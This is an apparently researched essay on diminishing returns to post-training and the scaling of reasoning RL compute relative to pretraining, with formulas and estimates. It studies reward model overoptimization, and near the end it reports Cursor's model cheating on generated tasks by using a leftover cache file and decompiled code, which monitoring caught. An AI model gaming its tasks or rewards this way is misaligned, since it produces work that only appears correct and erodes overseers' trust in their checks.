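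*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave an untuned model only the superficial part of what tuning teaches. This lowered the model's toxicity score to zero but raised its accuracy on school mathematics to only 14 percent, well below that of the fully tuned model.

The newest studies suggest that the saturation point depends on the skill. *EvoLM* (2025) tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 50,000 to 400,000 examples and found that results in the subject of the examples kept improving, though by less and less, while results in other subjects sometimes fell. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that coding agents, which fix software over many steps, solved 57.8 percent of problems after tuning on 60,000 examples, up from 6.2 percent with none, with little gain after 48,000. A second round of tuning can also do harm. *How2Everything* (2026) tuned three models on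 written procedures, and the versions that were already instruction-tuned all got worse, by 1 to 8 points.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) explains why both camps could find support. It measures how much information a developer must add to a model to reach a given score, defined as the length of the shortest program that does it, including any training examples in the program. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. But getting the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained could take gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account, post-training is valuable because it makes abilities from pretraining easy to reach, and the ceiling on the gain rises as pretrained models improve.

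### Too much of a learned reward

Preference learning has its own limit, because the reward model only approximates what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised heavily against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored its outputs, treating that score as the measure of true quality.

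True quality rose at first and then fell, even as the score from the small reward model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in true quality, and d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The constant α sets how quickly quality rises, and β sets how quickly the errors of the reward model catch up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

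$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

where the gain is βd*. The formula gives a gain of zero at d = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times the distance at the peak. A developer who overshoots by that much loses everything the method had gained.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times changed nothing, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. So in this experiment compute could not replace human judgments, which helps explain why developers spent so little compute on preference learning.

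*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula in which the peak, the best achievable gain, grows only as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The formula closely fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people. Over that 500-fold range, the square root of log M rises by only 40 percent. By my calculation from the formula, another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

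The test did not include human judges or full training of a language model. A plain logarithm fits some of the data almost as well, but both curves flatten quickly.

Newer methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their win rates rise and then fall, and that the formula from Gao's team also describes this pattern.

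### Budgets and methods kept growing

Each fixed recipe ran into diminishing returns, but developers kept changing their methods and spending more on post-training. Interconnects' *The state of post-training 2025* estimates that post-training Meta's first LLaMA in early 2023 cost well under $1 million and included only instruction tuning. Llama 2, later that year, cost $10–20 million and used 1.4 million pairs of answers for preference learning. Llama 3.1 cost more than $50 million in 2024 and had a post-training team of about 200 people.

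Most of that money went on people and data. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that spending on data labelling for leading models grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute spending grew only 1.3-fold. The compute figure looks low beside Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, spending on human data was clearly rising fast.

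Developers also found cheaper sources of examples. Davidson's team describes Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tuning took about 2.5 percent of the pretraining compute and produced a gain of roughly tenfold. This method works only for models weaker than the teacher, so it could not improve the best models of the time.

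Davidson's team expected this pattern in 2023. They thought some techniques, such as having a model answer many times and taking the most common answer, might be "one time gains", because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They expected other techniques to keep improving, and pointed to mathematics as an example. Researchers there first trained a checking model on whether final answers were right, then got a further gain of about eightfold by having people mark each step.

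Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until around September 2024, when reasoning RL gave developers a productive way to spend far more on post-training. Instruction tuning remained in use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as the opening stage of a broad set of post-training methods that grew out of preference learning. The recipe Interconnects gives for GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, begins with supervised tuning and continues with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agents, then for general use.

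### One gain or several?

Instruction tuning gave a one-time gain if the neglected input was human instructions and preferences. Going from no examples to a few tens of thousands produced a jump, and each further example added less. The compute figures also fit a one-time gain. Post-training used about 0.01 percent as much compute as pretraining for FLAN and 1.8 percent for InstructGPT. It was still around 1 percent for most models in 2024, when pretraining runs were far larger. For about two years, post-training compute grew roughly as fast as the rest of the compute budget, as one would expect after a catch-up phase.

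If we count all of post-training as the input, the pause was temporary. Human judgments had limited how much compute developers could usefully apply. A program that checks answers removes much of that limit because it can check any number of attempts. Reinforcement learning can also build on supervised tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* found that, in a 1-billion-parameter model, a small amount of supervised tuning was enough to teach the answer format, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

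One objection to this second view is that "post-training" is only a label for whatever happens after pretraining. Human preferences and checkable problems are different inputs, with different costs and limits, and a broad enough label would hide the point at which either ran out. The objection is right about the mechanism, since a forecaster could not have inferred from the returns to instruction tuning in 2022 that checkable rewards would work at scale two years later.

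It is better to treat each source of training signal as bounded and the number of sources as unknown. A return to trend after instruction tuning is hard to see because several estimates of progress after 2022 already include post-training gains. A forecaster who expects progress to fall back to its earlier rate after reasoning RL has to decide whether that rate includes a gain as large as instruction tuning's every few years.

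## How far could reasoning RL grow before it caught up with pretraining?

Until late 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so reasoning RL could grow about a hundredfold before it used as much compute as pretraining. That growth would only about double total compute. How long reasoning RL could keep growing with relatively little extra compute depends on how small it was at the start, and developers have published little about that.

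### The early budgets

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well on benchmarks. DeepSeek published far more about the training than OpenAI had.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's main run, which started from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and it uses about 37 billion of them for each token. At each step of the run, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a program checked the final answers, and training made the model more likely to produce the correct ones. Over the run, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent,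 and its answers became much longer.

DeepSeek did not say at first what this had cost, so Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated it. He took about 8,000 steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens from the published graphs, and assumed 65,536 answers per step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. With 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took

$$8{,}000 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}000 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times 8 \approx 6\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

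or about 20 percent of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into pretraining DeepSeek-V3. Erdil warned that the number of answers per step was his largest uncertainty.

That estimate was far too high. Guo and colleagues report 512 answers per step and 10,400 steps, and with those numbers the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2 percent of pretraining compute.

Reasoning training is larger relative to pretraining when measured in GPU time than in FLOP. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that all the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, so the reasoning stage took about 5.5 percent as much. The GPUs evidently did far fewer operations per hour than in pretraining, perhaps because a model has to write its answers one token at a time. A developer's reasoning RL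 can therefore match its pretraining in GPU time well before it does in FLOP, and public statements rarely make clear which measure they use.

Some reasoning models needed very little RL. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for RL, less than 1 percent of what Meta had used to pretrain the original Llama model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01 percent. But both models had first learned from reasoning written by other companies' models, so they are a poor guide to how much RL o1 or o3 required.

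OpenAI has given only a ratio for its own models. When it launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a graph in which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI thinks the axis counts only reasoning RL, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25 percent on AIME. A model with so little total training would be unlikely to score that high.

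### Statements from 2025 and 2026

xAI was probably the first large developer to reach parity. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reproduces a bar chart from its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, which suggests that RL took about as much compute as pretraining. The chart is the only evidence he gives for this.

Other labs were further behind. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Google used less than 5 percent as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5 percent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's post-training budget now exceeded 10 percent of the pretraining cost, and attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks to too little investment in post-training.

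The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced its new coding model in February 2026. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model as before, and post-training took more compute than pretraining that model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Digital Applied cites another firm's estimate that Cursor's own work accounted for about 85 percent of all the compute. That would be 5.7 times the compute of the original pretraining, but the figure is third-hand and may include extra pretraining.

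Cursor is an unusual case because it built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It did not pay for the original pretraining, so from the start it spent its own training budget on post-training and some continued pretraining.

| Model | Compute on RL or post-training, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 20% | Epoch AI's estimate, before DeepSeek published its figures |
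| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% of GPU time | DeepSeek's figures |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's figures |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from Microsoft's figures |
| o3 (April 2025) | unknown, but ten times o1's RL | OpenAI's graph |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | under 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
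| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | over 10% | DeepSeek's statement |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | over 100% | Cursor's statement, as reported by Digital Applied |

### Parity arithmetic

Suppose a developer spends P on pretraining and a fraction r of that on reasoning RL, for a total of P(1 + r). If the developer makes RL k times larger and leaves pretraining alone, the total grows by a factor of

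$$\frac{1 + kr}{1 + r}$$

The table applies this to successive tenfold increases in RL.

| RL as a share of pretraining, before and after | Growth in RL | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 10-fold | 1.09-fold |
| 10% to 100% | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100% to 1,000% | 10-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 10-fold | 9.2-fold |

The two increases before parity multiply RL by 100 but the total by slightly less than 2, while the next two multiply the total by about 50 for the same increase in RL. Amodei was describing the stage before parity when he said in January 2025 that the field was at a "crossover point", where a new method was still cheap to scale and could make big gains quickly. He expected companies to raise spending on RL to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

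OpenAI scaled reasoning RL tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that at that pace, RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year", and that it could then grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year.

The forecast does not require a precise starting point. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold a year, while total compute grows fourfold. At those rates, RL closes a hundredfold gap in 10 months and a thousandfold gap in 15. The estimate for R1 was about a hundred times too high, but an error of that size moves the date of parity by only 10 months.

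Once RL compute catches up with pretraining compute, its growth falls from 1,000-fold a year to 4-fold. OpenAI's graphs suggest that scores rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in RL compute. If so, growth in RL compute would raise scores only a fifth as much each year as it did before. Epoch AI cautioned that progress might depend less on compute than on better data and algorithms, in which case progress would slow less.

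The forecast was right for some developers and too early for others. xAI seems to have reached parity two months after it appeared, and Cursor nine months after. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity but had not reached it, and two months later Kourabi and Patel still considered Google's post-training small compared with other leading developers'. The best point to stop shifting compute to RL may also come before parity, since *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that the best share for RL in small models is only 20 to 28 percent of total compute.

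Cursor's next step is an example of growth after parity. The company says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### A tenfold gain at the start

The early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, according to Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark scores from pretraining compute for a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then paired each reasoning model with its likely ordinary counterpart, such as o1 with GPT-4o, and used the curve to estimate how much more pretraining compute the counterpart would have needed to match it.

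On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold. Across two mathematics benchmarks and several other pairs of models, the gains were mostly between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. A tenfold gain equals about 27 months of progress in pretraining algorithms, at the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. A tenfold gain is also close to the rough factor of 12 for all post-training between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

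Part of this gain comes from the model thinking longer when people use it, which makes each answer more expensive. To separate this effect from that of reasoning training, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On a logarithmic scale, about half the gain was present without extended thinking and the other half came from turning it on, so each effect was worth roughly threefold.

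The split is blurry, because the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied that number by a further 10 to 20.

Ho and Berg list several other weaknesses. They had few models to fit the curves to, and some of the models may have been trained on the test questions. The pairings are partly guesses, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Their method also ignores improvements in pretraining, and they think this could lead it to underestimate the gain from reasoning.

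The gain also depended heavily on the subject. With the longest thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times higher on a mathematics test than on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken, and reasoning barely helped on a test of creative writing. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. But benchmark questions tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning RL works best on such questions. A tenfold gain is therefore reasonable for mathematics and science tests but probably too high for work in general.

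### What does ten times more RL buy?

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared RL with inference, the compute used to run a model. He relied on two graphs of AIME scores that OpenAI published when it introduced o1. In one, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, and in the other, 100 times more inference raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

Both lines are nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase is therefore worth about 16.5 points if a developer spends it on RL and about 30 points if the user spends it on inference. The amount of extra inference that buys the same 16.5 points is

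$$10^{16.5/30} \approx 3.5$$

Ord estimates that 10 times more RL gives roughly the same gain as 3 times more inference, and that 10,000 times more RL roughly matches 100 times more inference.

Ord checked the ratio against later models. On OpenAI's training graph for o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the AIME score from about 26 to 88 percent, or 15.5 points for each factor of ten. o3 also matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, as expected from the ratio for a tenfold increase in RL. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of programming and science. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL it used for that model, so Ord has to assume it was ten times as much as for o3.

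RL was cheap to scale while it used very little compute compared with pretraining. If o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute and o3's was 1.1 times, then the tenfold increase in RL between them raised the total by less than 10 percent. That increase let users get the same results with a third of the inference. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled RL about a million-fold while at most doubling total training costs. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about a million. He expected one or two more tenfold increases beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

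Ord's comparison with pretraining is more speculative. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that such a step is worth about 1,000 times more inference, which by Ord's ratio would take a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean a million data centres of the same size. The estimate multiplies two rough exponents, and if their product were a third smaller, the requirement would fall from a million-fold to 10,000-fold, which would still be far out of reach for years.

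The poor scaling may come from how little information RL gives a model to learn from. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord calculates that a model late in pretraining can learn up to about 3 bits from each token of text. If the only feedback is whether an answer was right, the model learns at most one bit from the whole answer, which may be 10,000 tokens long. An attempt at the longest software tasks can take a million tokens, so RL would provide around a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same compute.

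This cannot by itself explain why RL scales poorly. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative, its line on the graph would move to the right but keep its slope. The slope falls only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on, for example because the answers get longer, as they did for R1. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute gives only ten times more steps, which would halve the slope.

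Ord qualifies the information argument by noting that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that one bit about whether a task succeeded may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that the limited information will make learning narrower, with models improving greatly at the tasks developers train them on and less elsewhere.

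### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, and that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models make use of longer outputs. It disputes what happens to the cost afterwards and how much the graphs can prove.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only to about a third. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the lower end of the range. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may overstate the abilities of small models,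 which do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that it could slow.

This addresses the worry that users will have to pay ever more for each answer, since they can wait a year for a given capability to become cheap. But it doesn't make RL any easier to scale, because a developer trying to pass the frontier has to pay the current price.

Epoch AI points out that Ord's slopes come from a few points on graphs that OpenAI published without full details. Slopes can also differ greatly between training methods. In one study, a method called Scaled RL gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, although the experiments were far smaller than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the training cost, so later models may well have used RL compute more efficiently.

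Doubling the slope would change Ord's conclusion considerably. Ten times more RL would then be worth about ten times more inference instead of three, and a million times more RL would be worth about a million times more inference instead of a thousand. But once RL matches pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL would still multiply total training compute by at least 5.5. The disagreement is therefore about how much each further increase in RL improves performance, and there is too little evidence to settle it.

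Ord's exchange rate also misses one kind of gain. Epoch AI notes that RL can let a model do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference. Cursor's results support this. If RL only taught a model to choose well among solutions it could already find, its average score would rise while its best score over many attempts stayed the same. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor found that both rose throughout RL training. This is the right kind of test for the question, though Cursor used its own tests, which covered only programming.

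### Tasks, environments and experiments

Reasoning RL could run short of more than compute. Guo and colleagues think it also needs hard questions and a reliable way to check the answers. These are easy to find in mathematics but not in writing, because no program can reliably check whether an essay is good.

DeepSeek tried using another model as the judge for general requests. As training went on, the judge's scores rose while the model got worse at competitive programming, the same pattern Gao's team had measured in preference learning. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training. Without a better judge, a developer with ten times the compute could not have used the extra compute productively on general requests.

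Even checkable tasks can run out. Pretraining began with an internet full of text, whereas developers have to construct most RL tasks. A programming task needs a working copy of a software project, a problem to solve, and tests that fail before the solution and pass after it. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5 percent. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2.

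More than 35 companies now sell environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises. Kourabi and Patel put the price of an imitation website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A few hundred websites would cost several million dollars, far less than a large training run, and developers can reuse them for later models. Environments for medicine or finance also need specialists to write tasks and grading rules, and that work is slower to scale than buying GPUs.

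Developers can generate tasks automatically. Cursor had to do this for Composer 2.5 because the model began to solve most of its training problems, leaving it little to learn from. Cursor selected and created harder problems during training and used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2. In one method, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

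The model also learned to cheat on some of these tasks. In one case it reconstructed a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, but each new batch of automatically generated tasks can contain loopholes nobody anticipated.

Longer tasks weaken the training signal, because an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and a single reward at the end gives little information about which decision went wrong. Cursor addressed this by inserting a short hint where the model made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after it called one that didn't exist. It then trained the model to act as it would have with the hint. This gives the model far more than one bit of information per attempt, so the limit Ord calculated is partly due to the reward scheme.

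Finally, the published budgets mostly count one successful run and leave out the experiments behind it. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that reasoning RL might not scale as far as expected if this overhead stayed high. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the team had to run each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, because the theory of RL is less developed than that of pretraining. Epoch AI also compared three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of research compute at all three.

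## Is there a best split between pretraining and reasoning RL?

The Chinchilla correction had an end point because, for any compute budget, one split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. If pretraining and reasoning RL also have a best split, RL's current catch-up should end there. If the best share for RL is the same at every scale, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total budget once developers reach that share. If the best share rises with the budget, developers have a reason to keep shifting compute towards RL, but the shift must slow over time because the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

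### Equal returns for two stages

Parameters and tokens multiply to give the compute bill, whereas pretraining and RL each have their own bill and the two add up. Call the pretraining compute P and the RL compute Q, with a fixed total C = P + Q. Let a be the improvement from one percent more pretraining and b the improvement from one percent more RL. The return per FLOP is then proportional to a/P for pretraining and b/Q for RL. At the best split these are equal, which gives

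$$\frac{Q}{C} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If every tenfold increase in a stage's compute adds a fixed amount to performance, a for pretraining and b for RL, then the best split is also fixed. Ord's figures allow a rough estimate of it. By those figures, 100 times more pretraining is worth about as much as a million times more RL, so a is about three times b and the best share for RL is about 25 percent.

The same assumption gives the compute-equivalent gain G from raising the RL share from s to the best share s*:

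$$G = \left(\frac{1-s^*}{1-s}\right)^{1-s^*}\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{s^*}$$

The table starts from an RL share of 1 percent. The second row shows the result if the product of Ord's two exponents is a third smaller, and the third row shows the result if the returns to RL are doubled, which Epoch AI thinks is possible.

| What 10 times more pretraining is worth | Best RL share | Gain from moving to it from 1% | Extra compute needed at parity |
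|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times more RL | 25% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 times more RL | 33% | 2.5 | 6% |
| 32 times more RL | 40% | 3.2 | 2% |

These gains are about as large as Chinchilla's. They exclude what users gain by letting a model think longer, and they depend on slopes from a few published graphs. The last column suggests that going past the best share wastes little compute. By Ord's reading, xAI trained Grok 4 with equal compute for pretraining and RL. That puts RL above its best share in every row, but would have wasted at most 14 percent of the compute.

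### The whole pipeline in chess

Nobody has measured the best split for a frontier model, since that would take many large training runs at both stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured it in chess, where models can be tiny and a computer can check every move.

The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and pretrained on up to 52 billion tokens of games that people had played on the website Lichess. Each move took four tokens, from a vocabulary of 81. The models then learned, through supervised tuning on 33,000 chess puzzles, to reason before choosing a move by writing out several possible continuations, using only chess moves.

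In the RL stage the models practised on about 62,000 puzzles. They got a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The team ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

The team used 6N FLOP per pretraining token, as in the Chinchilla paper, and 10N per RL token. The RL figure covers generating the token, scoring it with a frozen reference copy of the model, and training on it.

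### A joint law

The models' scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute. The researchers found that they could predict both the height and the slope of each line from pretraining:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} Q - 20\big)$$

R is the fraction of puzzles that the model solves on a single attempt. L is the pretraining loss and T the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted form of f is

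$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

Models with lower pretraining loss therefore score higher after RL. The slope g rises with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and, about half as strongly, with the logarithm of model size.

The paper also gives constants for f at other amounts of RL compute. Together they predict the following scores on puzzles of medium difficulty.

| Pretraining loss | 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | Gain per tenfold increase |
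|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9.1% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 2.6 points |
| 0.50 | 16.6% | 20.4% | 24.2% | 3.8 points |
| 0.45 | 32.4% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 5.4 points |

A model with a loss of 0.45 gains twice as much from each tenfold increase in RL as a model with a loss of 0.55. RL is also a poor substitute for pretraining here. A model with a loss of 0.50 would need about 100,000 times more RL to close its 19-point gap with the 0.45 model, assuming each tenfold increase kept adding the same number of points.

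To test the law, the researchers left out one run at a time, refitted f and g, and predicted the missing run. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when they also predicted the pretraining loss, and 1 point when they used the measured loss.

They looked for the same pattern in text, using a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pretraining again predicted higher scores after RL and steeper improvement. They did not work out a best split for text.

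### The best share at two budgets

For a model of fixed size, the best RL share rose steeply with the budget. With 20 million parameters, it rose from 5 to 32 percent along the frontier of best results. When the team also used the law to choose model size, the best share rose only from about 20 percent, with a model of 50 million parameters, to about 28 percent, with one of 680 million.

A simplified version of the law makes the difference easier to follow. Take a model that is too small to get its loss below 0.45, whatever the amount of text, and let its loss be

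$$L = 0.45 + 0.05\left(\frac{P}{10^{18}}\right)^{-0.68}$$

The exponent is the one that the researchers fitted for tokens, and the other numbers are invented. Use f as above and assume that each tenfold increase in RL adds 4.5 points. Searching for the split with the highest score gives these results:

| Total budget | Best RL share | Pretraining | RL | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 17% | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 10.0% |
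| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 33% | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 30.0% |

RL's best share of the budget rises because the model's size limits how much pretraining can help. At the larger budget, one percent more pretraining improves the score less than half as much as it did at the smaller one, while one percent more RL helps as much as before. A developer can avoid this limit by building a larger model. Pretraining then keeps improving the score, so RL's best share rises much more slowly when model size can change.

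Moving to the new best share hardly matters, though. If the developer kept RL at 17 percent at the larger budget, the score would be 29.5 percent instead of 30.0, a gap that about 8 percent more compute would close. The researchers also found that a wide range of shares gave close to the best predicted score, although the whole range moved up with the budget.

In the team's fit, the best model size grows as pretraining compute to the power 0.63, so going from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes roughly 65 times more pretraining compute. Because RL's best share rises from 20 to 28 percent over that range, total compute grows about 70-fold and RL compute about 100-fold. If a developer on this path raised total compute 5-fold a year, RL compute would grow 5.7-fold, only slightly faster than the total. During the catch-up, RL compute was growing tenfold every few months.

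### Why the chess figure does not carry over

Extending the chess trend in a straight line to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would put the best RL share above half, but that means extrapolating almost seven orders of magnitude from data that span about three.

The researchers tested how well the law extends to larger models by leaving out all the runs of one model size at a time. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, a 680-million-parameter model. The law was therefore least accurate for larger models, which are the ones a forecaster would want to predict. Some of that error would shift all splits equally, but the rest could change which split looks best, because a good split is often within a point of the best one.

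RL is also easier in chess than in language, because every puzzle has one right answer, the reward is never wrong, and the model needs no knowledge of the world beyond the board. The team does not present its exponents as predictions for language models.

The best share of compute for RL also depends on how people use the model. On a single attempt, RL always helped. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the larger models gained almost nothing from RL and sometimes got slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer whose users can check many answers and keep the best one should therefore devote less compute to RL than one whose users see a single answer.

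The formula b/(a+b) gives the best share of whatever resource the developer is trying to economise on. RL does far fewer operations per GPU-hour than pretraining, as DeepSeek's figures showed. A developer who pays by the GPU-hour and should spend 25 percent of that time on RL would therefore spend a much smaller share of its FLOP on RL.

### Curves that level off

All these estimates assume that scores keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute. They cannot do so forever, since no model can solve more than 100 percent of problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying the shape of the curve. They fitted an S-shaped function with a ceiling:

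$$R(Q) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (Q_{\text{mid}}/Q)^{k}}$$

R₀ is the score before RL, R_max is the ceiling, Q_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments, k was about 2 for the paper's best recipe. With that value, a run reaches 90 percent of the possible gain at three times Q_mid and 99 percent at about ten times Q_mid.

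The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then doubled the length of the run. The new scores fell close to the curve.

On an S-shaped curve, the return to RL is highest at the midpoint. Once a model has made 90 percent of its gain, one percent more RL compute adds about a third as much as it did at the midpoint. The best share of compute for RL should then fall, unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

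Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. Storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, although both slowed learning at first. A larger model helped too. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. The ceiling thus depends on the model and recipe, and a developer who reaches it can still gain by going back to pretraining.

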